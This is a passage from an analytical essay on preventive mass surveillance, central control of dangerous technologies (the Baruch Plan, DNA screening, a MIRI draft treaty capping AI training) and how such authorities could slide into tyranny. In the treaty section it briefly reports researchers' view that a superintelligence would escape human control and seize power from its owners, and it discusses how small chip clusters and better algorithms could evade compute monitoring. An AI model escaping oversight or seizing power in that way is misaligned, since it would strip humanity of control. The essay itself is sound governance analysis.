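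Bostrom writes that in the easy-bomb world, once a few great cities lay in ruins, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if that would forestall another attack. Under this policy, which is cruder than the Panopticon, the police would jail anyone who, according to some unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He is predicting how frightened people would react, not recommending the policy, and he offers no survey to support the prediction. Applied to the numbers here, that ratio would mean jailing 820,000 innocent people a year, or 8.2 million after ten years if nobody dared to release them.

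He also suggests milder versions in his notes. The authorities might only bar people under weak suspicion from buying the equipment they would need, or make only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. Suppose such a list covered 1 percent of humanity and somehow included nine out of ten plotters. The other 99 percent of people would not have to wear the tag, but 820 plotters would go unwatched. The list could be worthwhile against a weapon that takes hundreds of attackers to bring down civilization, but useless against one that takes a single attacker.

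In another of his variations, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see the original if at least ten of them vote to investigate. If each citizen independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, only about 3 percent of innocent clips would get ten votes. But all 100 would be watching the same clip, so a plot that looked exactly like laboratory work would probably fool them all.

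### Research, states and places that refuse

A scientist who wants to make a vaccine and one who wants to start a plague may grow the same virus with the same equipment. Because a camera can't record their intentions, the difference might become visible only when one of them carries a vial out of the building. An officer would then have minutes to intervene instead of months.

Current software for spotting odd behavior in video has a related weakness. As ICWA explains, engineers train it on large amounts of footage to learn what is usual in a particular place, rather than giving it a list of suspicious acts, and it then flags whatever is rare. On a station platform, a crowd pressing toward the edge at 7:35 in the morning is part of the normal commute, but one person drifting toward the edge at noon sets off an alert. Rarity is a poor guide to danger in a laboratory, where the software could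 miss a plotter who works there every day and flag a colleague who is trying a new method.

Engineers could instead train the software to recognize the steps of a particular attack. They would first have to know those steps, and everyone who learned them could also carry them out. There might also be little time. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a result one week and a blogger explains the next how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours to respond, whereas a reliable worldwide system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused, although he admits that even an idle system could make oppression more likely.

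Preventive surveillance would not restrain the states that run it, because a government that makes its citizens wear tags controls the recordings and can exempt the staff of its own weapons program. Stronger control at home could also make wars worse, though Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify.

If one person in a million were a plotter and 1 percent of humanity lived in places that refused to join, the system would leave about 82 plotters unwatched, even before any others moved there. That is far too many if one person could use a weapon to kill billions. The unwatched population would have to be under about 10,000 to keep the chance that it included a plotter below 1 percent.

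Bostrom concludes that a state refusing to watch its citizens would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it governed well and refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to its neighbors would be far greater.

### What mass surveillance has caught so far

Nobody has ever operated anything like the Panopticon. The best-known evidence about watching everyone comes from a much more limited program, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government claimed authority to collect them under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law.

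In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified briefings, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation" (quoted in ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*). The board also looked closely at a handful of investigations and, according to Free Government Information, found none in which the program had directly helped uncover a previously unknown plot. Three of the board's five members endorsed the conclusions and two dissented.

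In 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the agency's data collection. Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of Snowden, writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency spent billions of dollars on its system but could show only that it had helped to catch someone who gave $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

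Congress later banned bulk collection under this authority and replaced it with a narrower program. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NSA had shut down the narrower program after weighing its intelligence value against its costs, legal compliance problems and unreliable data.

Surveillance may work on ordinary criminals mainly by deterring them, which leaves no cases to count, as its defenders sometimes argue. But this doesn't support the argument for the Panopticon, because the Panopticon is meant to stop people whom nothing deters.

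Surveillance that starts with a suspect has a better record. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to target the communications of particular foreigners abroad, and Landau and Lubin (2020) call it "pivotal" in tracking and preventing plots against the United States. They report that the bulk phone records were losing value because terrorists had moved from phone calls and text messages to internet services. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that surveillance under Section 702 also collected the messages of Americans in contact with the targets, and that the section lapsed in June 2026.

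This evidence counts against the idea that collecting records on everybody will by itself expose the dangerous few. It is less relevant to a system in which everyone wears a camera. Someone working alone in a garage may phone nobody and so leave nothing in the call records, but a worn camera would show the workbench. Targeted surveillance may also miss such a person, because it needs a lead and a careful loner may not give one.

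### What the technology can do in 2026

The phone-records program also lacked enough analysis. Ball says the NSA's ability to make sense of so much data in real time lagged behind its wish to "collect it all." The high cost of human labor has long limited how many people a state could watch, a point Schneier (2026) takes from the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal.

Large language models, the AI programs behind today's chatbots, can do much of that labor cheaply. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) describes studies in which such models matched anonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's ages, incomes and locations from their posts. Much of the data for such surveillance is for sale. Just Security reports that the US government buys detailed records of Americans' movements and associations from data brokers without counting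 this as surveillance, and that language models make it faster and easier to draw inferences about large populations from such data.

Cameras have changed in a similar way. Flock Safety, an American company with a network of cameras that read license plates, told the public for years that its technology could not identify or track individuals. WIRED's *Flock Has a Powerful New AI Tool for Police* reports that the company has built a tool that does both. The tool draws on cameras in more than 6,000 communities, and it can pick out drivers by their patterns of movement or list a driver's "associates" from the cars that pass the same cameras together. By linking plates to police files and commercial databases, it can supply names, home addresses and relatives. Constantin (2026), in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, points out that police can start a search without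 a plate, a name or even a crime. Flock says it is still testing the tool with a small group of police agencies and the finished product may differ.

Police can also search video using questions in ordinary language. An officer could ask for a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times in a short period. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, considers this kind of search the interesting new development, and quotes a European official whose country uses such software in its cities: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects".

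Ball concludes that all-pervasive surveillance no longer has to wait for new technology and is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". He makes a good case for this when the aim is to identify and follow protesters in an American city. Stopping a secret weapon is much harder. Flock's cameras can show that a car stood outside a garage, but not what its owner was doing inside. Most of these tools help police search for someone after an event or a tip, rather than watch billions of people at once for an act that nobody has seen before. 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report, observes that AI also can't reliably tell that a particular person will commit a robbery at seven tomorrow evening.

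The same report cites an early trial in Britain, where the government launched a national center for police AI in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. The government says AI cut the work of reviewing 800 hours of video to about three hours in that trial. Freedom tags on 8.2 billion people would record 197 billion hours a day. Even at the British rate, reviewing it all would take 740 million hours of human work a day, or about 92 million officers on eight-hour shifts. Bostrom's $140 per person would pay each officer roughly $12,400 a year, leaving nothing for the tags. Software could greatly reduce the number of officers needed by filtering out the hours people spend asleep and much of their daily routine. But the British police were investigating a known crime and had some idea of what to look for.

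## How central control of a dangerous technology would work

Central control places a dangerous technology, or its key inputs, under one authority that can inspect and forbid. The idea is that some dangerous technologies depend on something rare, such as a metal ore or a chip that only a handful of factories can make. The authority could watch that input and leave most people alone, whereas a system of cameras has to find a few plotters among billions of innocent people.

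The authority takes over the scarce input or licenses everyone who handles it. Inspectors check that none of it goes missing and that nobody has a secret supply. A state could still throw the inspectors out and build the weapon openly, so somebody must be able to stop it before it finishes. The time the state would need to build the weapon is its *breakout time*. With a year's warning, other governments could negotiate, impose sanctions and prepare for war, but with only a week's they would have to attack almost at once or give up.

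A dangerous technology is easiest to control when an input it requires comes from a few large, visible sites and has few other uses. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials, so an authority could only watch people. Most real technologies fall between these cases, and as they become cheaper, controlling their inputs gets harder and an authority has to rely more on watching people.

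### Owning the world's uranium

After the Second World War, US Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) recounts that Acheson turned for help to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

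*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. Governments and universities could still operate small research reactors, which produce too little of this material to matter. They would lease their fuel from the Authority, which would first "denature" it to make it harder to use in a weapon.

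The consultants rejected letting each country run its own mines under inspection, because inspectors would have had to find out whether the owners intended to use the uranium peacefully. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. In the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". People monitoring a virus laboratory through cameras would still have to judge what the researchers intended.

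The consultants also thought that a secret program would need so many large and unusual steps between the mine and the bomb that nobody could hide it, so they expected little large-scale inspection beyond control of raw materials. Geologists would need the right to enter any region, but the consultants hoped to use that right less as surveys ruled areas out.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. The plan, set out in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), kept international ownership and gave the Authority the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger. The Authority would have known more about bombs than any government. It would also have spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing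 those on its soil, but this would not have stopped the Authority itself from abusing its power.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Each of the five great powers could veto UN Security Council action, and he thought debate there would take too long. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, notes that Acheson and Lilienthal had not gone nearly so far. Time reported in 1946 that delegates applauded Baruch's speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

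### Why the Soviet Union refused

The United States proposed to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a different order. He proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its veto over punishment for violations while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without proof that the Soviets weren't building their own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop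 its own. The United States was also rapidly demobilizing its conventional forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the United States would lose nearly all of its atomic advantages once the plan was fully working. But the Americans expected to lose their monopoly anyway, and the plan would only speed this up.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposal on December 31, 1946. The Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It was also unwilling to give up its veto. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of being adopted, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

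The Soviet government might have rejected the Baruch Plan even without its veto clause and with milder punishment, since it was already rushing to build its own bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan failed before anyone could test its inspections, so its history shows how hard it is to get rivals to accept central control, but not whether the controls would have worked.

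### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that controlling atomic energy would not be enough, because states that kept their armies would start making bombs again as soon as they went to war. He repeated this argument in his 1955 manifesto with Albert Einstein against nuclear weapons. Baruch's speech included a similar warning from the American, British and Canadian leaders, who had declared in 1945 that no safeguards could be guaranteed to stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

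Russell's remedy was a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946, he argued that the United States and its allies should create one and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He hoped the Soviets would give way, but thought that if they didn't, a war while only one side had atomic bombs would be far less terrible than a later war in which both did. In a 1959 BBC interview, he acknowledged that he had favored threatening war, and added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

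Russell's argument depends on how likely a later nuclear war was. An attack in 1948 would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that, eight decades later, has not happened. The absence of that war doesn't prove the danger was small, because the world may have been lucky. But Russell could only predict the later war, and his threat would have made an earlier one more likely whether or not his prediction was right.

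A government founded on an ultimatum would also have started out under the control of whoever issued the ultimatum. A Soviet citizen in 1948 might reasonably have doubted that the Americans would later share their power.

### DNA made to order

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want. The company then makes the molecule and ships it. Someone who wanted to build a virus from a published sequence, without a sample to start from, would need synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

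The companies would compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and, if it matched, check that the customer had a legitimate reason to want it. An authority would license the companies, audit their checks and punish anyone who sold without a license. It would know who had ordered which sequences, but it wouldn't need cameras in every laboratory.

Such an authority would still miss some attacks. A list of known dangerous sequences would not include newly designed ones, and a customer with a good reputation may have bad intentions. Someone could also order a gene in short, separate pieces, so companies would have to check short sequences and share information about their customers. The greatest difficulty is that laboratories can already make DNA themselves with small machines. If these machines become cheap and capable enough, the authority will have to control them or their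 chemical ingredients, and the only further step may be to monitor biologists themselves.

The rules that governments had issued by mid-2025 fell well short of central control. Several large companies had agreed among themselves in 2009 to screen DNA orders, and British guidance published in 2024 was voluntary. A stricter American framework of the same year required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. Screening was to cover sequences of at least 200 letters at first, with a planned reduction to 50. But the framework did not bind private buyers who received no federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

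### A treaty to stop superintelligent AI

The most detailed recent plan for central control is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote out 15 treaty articles with commentary. Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks, and some researchers believe it would probably escape human control and kill everyone. The plan goes further than *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

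The scarce input in their plan is the specialized chip. Developers create a large AI model by *training* it, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of these chips. The draft would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is lower than the amount used to train leading models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

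To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The researchers assume that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. Together, they would perform about

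16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

A training run at the lower limit of 10²² operations would take them about a week, so someone could complete one in secret. A run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ would take about two years.

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion that big data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

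Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 is well below the size they are confident could be detected from outside, so the police would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informers to find small clusters.

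Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so the chips could still run models but not train them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites, but its job is much simpler, because chips, unlike uranium, can be switched to a different use by loading a new program.

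### From chips to researchers

If the authority controlled only the chips, better software would gradually defeat it. The researchers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ operations.

This falls to 10²² after about 4.2 years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in a week what would now take them two years. If the trend continued for ten years, one H100 could do the same work in about five hours. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that long, but the halt might have to last for decades.

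The authority could keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. Their draft would instead restrict research on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

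These controls apply to people rather than objects, because someone can have an idea without buying any chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Each country would set penalties for forbidden research, and a footnote suggests that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

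The researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, or roughly one in 1.6 million of the 8.2 billion people the Panopticon would watch. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The company staff are the right group to watch only if progress continues to depend on large companies. Two people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might neither work for a leading company nor attend the top conferences, and the researchers admit that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

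### Who would hold the power

The MIRI draft gives a veto to both the United States and China, which would form the first Executive Council, whereas Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto. The council would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could make a surprise visit to a suspected secret site, so either country could block a search of its own territory. Each would instead rely heavily on its own spies and satellites. The veto makes the plan more acceptable to the two governments than Baruch's was to Stalin, but it weakens inspections where a violation would be most dangerous.

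Other countries would have much less power. They could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Training runs above the lower limit, in any country, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it.

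Under the draft, countries would normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. They could not annex territory or use the danger as an excuse to overthrow a government, and they would have to stop once the threat ended. The council would review each attack afterward. But because it acts by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block it from condemning its own attack.

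Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of scientists. The investor Peter Thiel has attacked plans for world control of technology on similar grounds. The researchers answer that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". Without a halt, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, those people could gain more power than anyone has ever had. The researchers say a halt would give the world time to prevent this, and they want to limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

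But a superintelligence can make its owners tyrants only if it obeys them, and these researchers think nobody is on course to build one that does. They think that if development continues, the machine will more likely take power from everybody, including its owners. Their case for the treaty must therefore rest mostly on preventing extinction. The comparison between the two tyrannies matters more to a reader who expects developers to control their machines.

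An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), was less favorable to the halt on this point. It rated four possible futures for their risk of a bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. An international halt was rated "Mid", the same as light regulation much like today's, while an American government project to build superintelligence before anyone else was rated "High". The ratings are consistent with the later claim if light regulation usually leads to such a national project, and Barnett and Scher do expect governments to become more involved. But the ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher favor one of the options they rated.

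### What governments had agreed by October 2026

As of October 2026, no international agreement capped the size of AI training runs, required governments to declare their chips, or gave foreign inspectors access to data centers. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but they did not agree to limit how powerful AI could become.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their treaty in six stages. It starts with joint declarations and shared information, then moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Countries negotiate binding limits in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. The early talks and voluntary commitments can build trust, but a government or company that breaks a voluntary promise keeps its chips and faces no inspections.

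In his essay for Persuasion, Miotti describes two American measures from 2026. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. His administration later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both. The second measure was closer to central control because it was compulsory, but only one government imposed it, and it restricted who could use finished models, not what anyone could train.

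Miotti thinks existing diplomatic tools could achieve a ban, though he sees very little interest in international cooperation in Washington. He notes that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence. Such appeals may create support for a treaty, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect data centers.

### Ranking the proposals

These schemes differ in how much the authority must know about people and how much force it might need. The table starts with the schemes that require the least knowledge and ends with Bostrom's Panopticon for comparison.

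| Scheme | What the authority must know | What force it might need |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's world government | Which states have armies and major weapons | War against a great power that refuses to join |
| Baruch's atomic authority | Where uranium and thorium are, and who runs mines and plants | Swift punishment of states, perhaps by war |
| Monitored DNA companies | Who orders which sequences, and why | Police and licensing officers, plus pressure on states that shelter unlicensed sellers |
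| MIRI's AI treaty | Where chips are, what they are computing, and what certain researchers are working on | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, airstrikes |
| Bostrom's Panopticon | What everyone is doing | Police who can quickly reach anyone, plus pressure on states that refuse to take part |

This ranking is partly a matter of judgment. Baruch's geologists would have had access to every country, but a survey of uranium deposits reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life. A DNA company sees only its customers' orders, which reveal what particular scientists are working on.

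Russell's scheme is the least intrusive in the table, because his government could have ignored what its citizens did at home. But it first had to disarm the Soviet Union, which might have started a world war. DNA companies could read thousands of scientists' orders but would rarely need to do more than refuse to ship. Someone who mainly fears a police state would therefore rank these proposals differently from someone who mainly fears war.

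A scheme's place in the ranking can also change after governments adopt it. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. An authority that began by guarding data centers would then have to search homes and offices too, or accept that it could no longer stop everyone.

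## How a protective power could turn into a tyranny

An authority strong enough to stop every secret weapon could use the same officers and records for many other purposes. Its founders might want only to prevent plagues and bombs, but they won't run it forever, and the public may not be able to take control from their successors.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

In June 2013, soon after Snowden's first revelations, the legal scholars Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in the *Chicago Tribune*. They argued that after twelve years the program's critics couldn't point to a single abuse. Julian Sanchez, Pilon's colleague at the libertarian Cato Institute, responded in a post on the institute's site, *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program*.

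Sanchez disputed the claim about abuse, but he also thought it was the wrong test. He asked instead whether building the system shifts the balance too far toward government control, even if nobody has misused it yet. He imagined that every home had compulsory cameras, that the police could turn them on only with a warrant, and that the police scrupulously obeyed this rule for many years. The cameras would still be "difficult to dismantle", and future officials could turn them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

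Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) gave this danger a name. A ruler who inherits a surveillance system doesn't have to recruit informers or install cameras, only switch it on. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's passage when he concedes that even an idle system is a risk.

A good record so far is therefore weak evidence about the long run. Suppose the authority gets a new leader every five years, and each one has a 2 percent chance of being both willing and able to use it for tyranny. The chance that at least one of *n* leaders does so is

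1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each leader of the authority had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant would be 33 percent after a century, with 20 leaders, and 55 percent after two centuries, with 40. The 2 percent is invented, and the leaders' chances would not really be independent, since good institutions would lower all of them. But people can't un-invent a dangerous technology, so the authority might have to last for centuries, and it would have to stay out of the wrong hands the whole time.

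### A faction seizes the controls

Anyone who wants to rule the world today has to defeat or win over many separate governments, most of which have armies. If one authority had the power to overrule them all, a faction would need to capture only that authority. The faction could win an election, stage a coup or spend years placing its members in senior posts. It could then search the surveillance records for people likely to resist and arrest them before they organized. Bostrom calls a world government of this kind a single point of failure.

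Plotters have always needed help from people who might refuse it. Soldiers may not fire, and clerks may warn the victims. A Panopticon that relied on millions of human officers would keep this protection, because a faction could hardly be sure of them all. But its designers would want to save money by replacing most of the officers with software, and each replacement would remove somebody who might refuse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI surveillance has already greatly increased what states can know about individuals and their power over them. They were writing about existing systems such as facial recognition and predictive policing, not a future world government.

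National governments could stop a seizure if they kept armies of their own, or if the authority could act only with the consent of several independent bodies. But a country strong enough to resist a captured authority may also be strong enough to refuse an honest one's inspectors. Baruch's plan had this difficulty in 1946, because the more easily the Authority could punish the Soviet Union, the more the Soviet Union had to fear from whoever controlled the Authority.

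### The mandate widens

Officials could turn a protective authority into a tyranny without a coup by extending its powers a little at a time. The process starts with a real danger and a law whose limits are open to interpretation.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the US government obtain records relevant to an investigation. According to the Cato Institute post, officials reasoned that everybody's phone records were relevant because some would probably matter to a future investigation. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write the Act, protested that Congress had meant to allow access to particular information for specific investigations. The public could not object to this reading of the law while the program was secret. Sanchez (2013) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in December that a pattern had begun to emerge across several areas of intelligence, starting with powers that the public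 had understood as broad but limited when Congress granted them.

Officials may also use information for new purposes. American law lets them keep evidence of ordinary crimes they come across during foreign-intelligence surveillance and pass it to the police. This is easy to defend in a single case, since an officer looking for homemade viruses could hardly be expected to ignore a kidnapping. But if stopping kidnappings justifies looking, so may stopping burglaries, then tax evasion, and eventually illegal political meetings.

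Some officials break the rules. The Justice Department's Inspector General found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records. FBI staff had made false statements to phone companies and to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. They had improperly acquired journalists' phone records and used national-security powers in cases that had nothing to do with national security. After discovering the problems internally, superiors had tried to cover them up.

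The Americans did interrupt this process, through an inspector, a leaker, journalists, an oversight board and finally Congress. Democratic institutions can therefore reverse a secret expansion of power, though in this case it took years. They also needed a leaker who could go abroad. Snowden met reporters in Hong Kong and then received asylum in Russia. Under a world authority, a future leaker would have no foreign country to flee to.

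Bostrom's argument supports policing only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. Writing that limit into a constitution would help, because judges could then block the use of surveillance against tax evasion. But somebody has to decide what nearly everyone opposes, and officials who control the cameras could frighten people out of saying what they think.

### The emergency never ends

Governments can gain power much faster in a crisis. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described this happening in the United States during the two world wars and the Great Depression. The public demanded action, and the government took on new powers. After the crisis it gave up some but not all, so the next expansion started from a higher level. This is often called a ratchet, after a wheel that turns in only one direction. In 1943, for example, Congress required employers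 to withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do.

Higgs thought that crises also changed people's ideas about what government should do. Citizens who have lived under an emergency measure for several years may come to find it normal, and the staff of the agency that runs it want to keep their jobs. But the ratchet is only a tendency, since the United States did end wartime rationing and press censorship. Some of the growth that followed these crises might also have happened anyway as the country became richer and more urban.

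A black ball would make the ratchet much harder to reverse. A ruler who wants to keep wartime powers has to explain why they are still necessary after the enemy surrenders. But once anyone can make a deadly virus in a garage, the emergency lasts until somebody finds a defense, and an official who calls for continued vigilance may be right. The public may also be unable to check whether the official is right, because the authority has a good reason to keep details secret if they would help an attacker. The same secrecy would protect an official who had invented the threat.

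Laws that expire unless legislators renew them can interrupt this route. Section 702, for example, had an expiry date and lapsed in 2026. Legislators would find it much harder to let a system lapse if it were the only protection against a virus that could kill billions. Bostrom suggests that starting a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one from being started in a panic. Higgs's history supports at least his concern about building such a system during an emergency.

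### Ruthless people reach the top

A wicked leader would make all of these routes more dangerous, though none of them requires one. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits. *Machiavellianism* is a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends without regard to morality. *Narcissism* involves an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration. *Psychopathy* combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt, and *sadism* is pleasure in other people's pain. Most people have at least a little of some of these traits, but very few would kill old friends to secure their position or enjoy watching torture.

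Althaus and Baumann give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main examples. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the filming of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him, and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. People like this may be more common among leaders than in the general population, partly because they want power more than others do and their willingness to deceive helps them get it.

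Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent in this sense, and such a person is ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. The share of leaders who are malevolent is then

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9 percent.

The chance that at least one of ten successive leaders is malevolent would be about 62 percent. A post with power over the whole world might attract such people even more strongly.

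The evidence that malevolent leaders cause the harm is less firm than the examples suggest. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule was disastrous than in those whose rule went well. Political instability and extreme ideology may matter more than personality, and researchers cannot give psychological tests to dictators who have died. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge these difficulties and say they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and global totalitarianism. They also list people who rose within fairly autocratic systems and used their power comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and King Juan Carlos of Spain.

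Short terms and divided powers would limit the damage a bad leader could do, as long as the leader could not abolish them. Elections are a limited safeguard, since a skilled manipulator may be very good at winning them. A world authority would also have only one top leader, so a bad choice would affect everyone, whereas a bad choice in one country still leaves people elsewhere with their own leaders.

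### What surveillance does to the people it covers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, built one of the densest networks of informers in history. In the 1980s its unofficial informers made up more than 1 percent of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied what happened afterward in the places with the most informers. Simply comparing counties could have misled them, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state or where the economy was weak. So they compared places on either side of administrative borders, where circumstances were likely to be similar but the intensity of spying could differ. They combined this with an *instrumental variable*, a statistical method for trying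 to isolate differences in spying that came from the Stasi's own organization and not from local conditions.

The study found that more spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after Germany reunified in 1990. It also led to lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The results compare more spying with less, and the method assumes that nothing else important changed at the same borders.

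Bostrom suggests that a Panopticon might encourage beneficial activities that a lack of trust now prevents. The Stasi findings are evidence against this but don't refute it. East Germans who suspected surveillance had reason to fear a friend or colleague, whereas people wearing freedom tags would know the camera was watching and wouldn't have to wonder which neighbor was an informer. But each tag would also record everything the neighbors said in its wearer's presence, so everyone would in effect be an informer.

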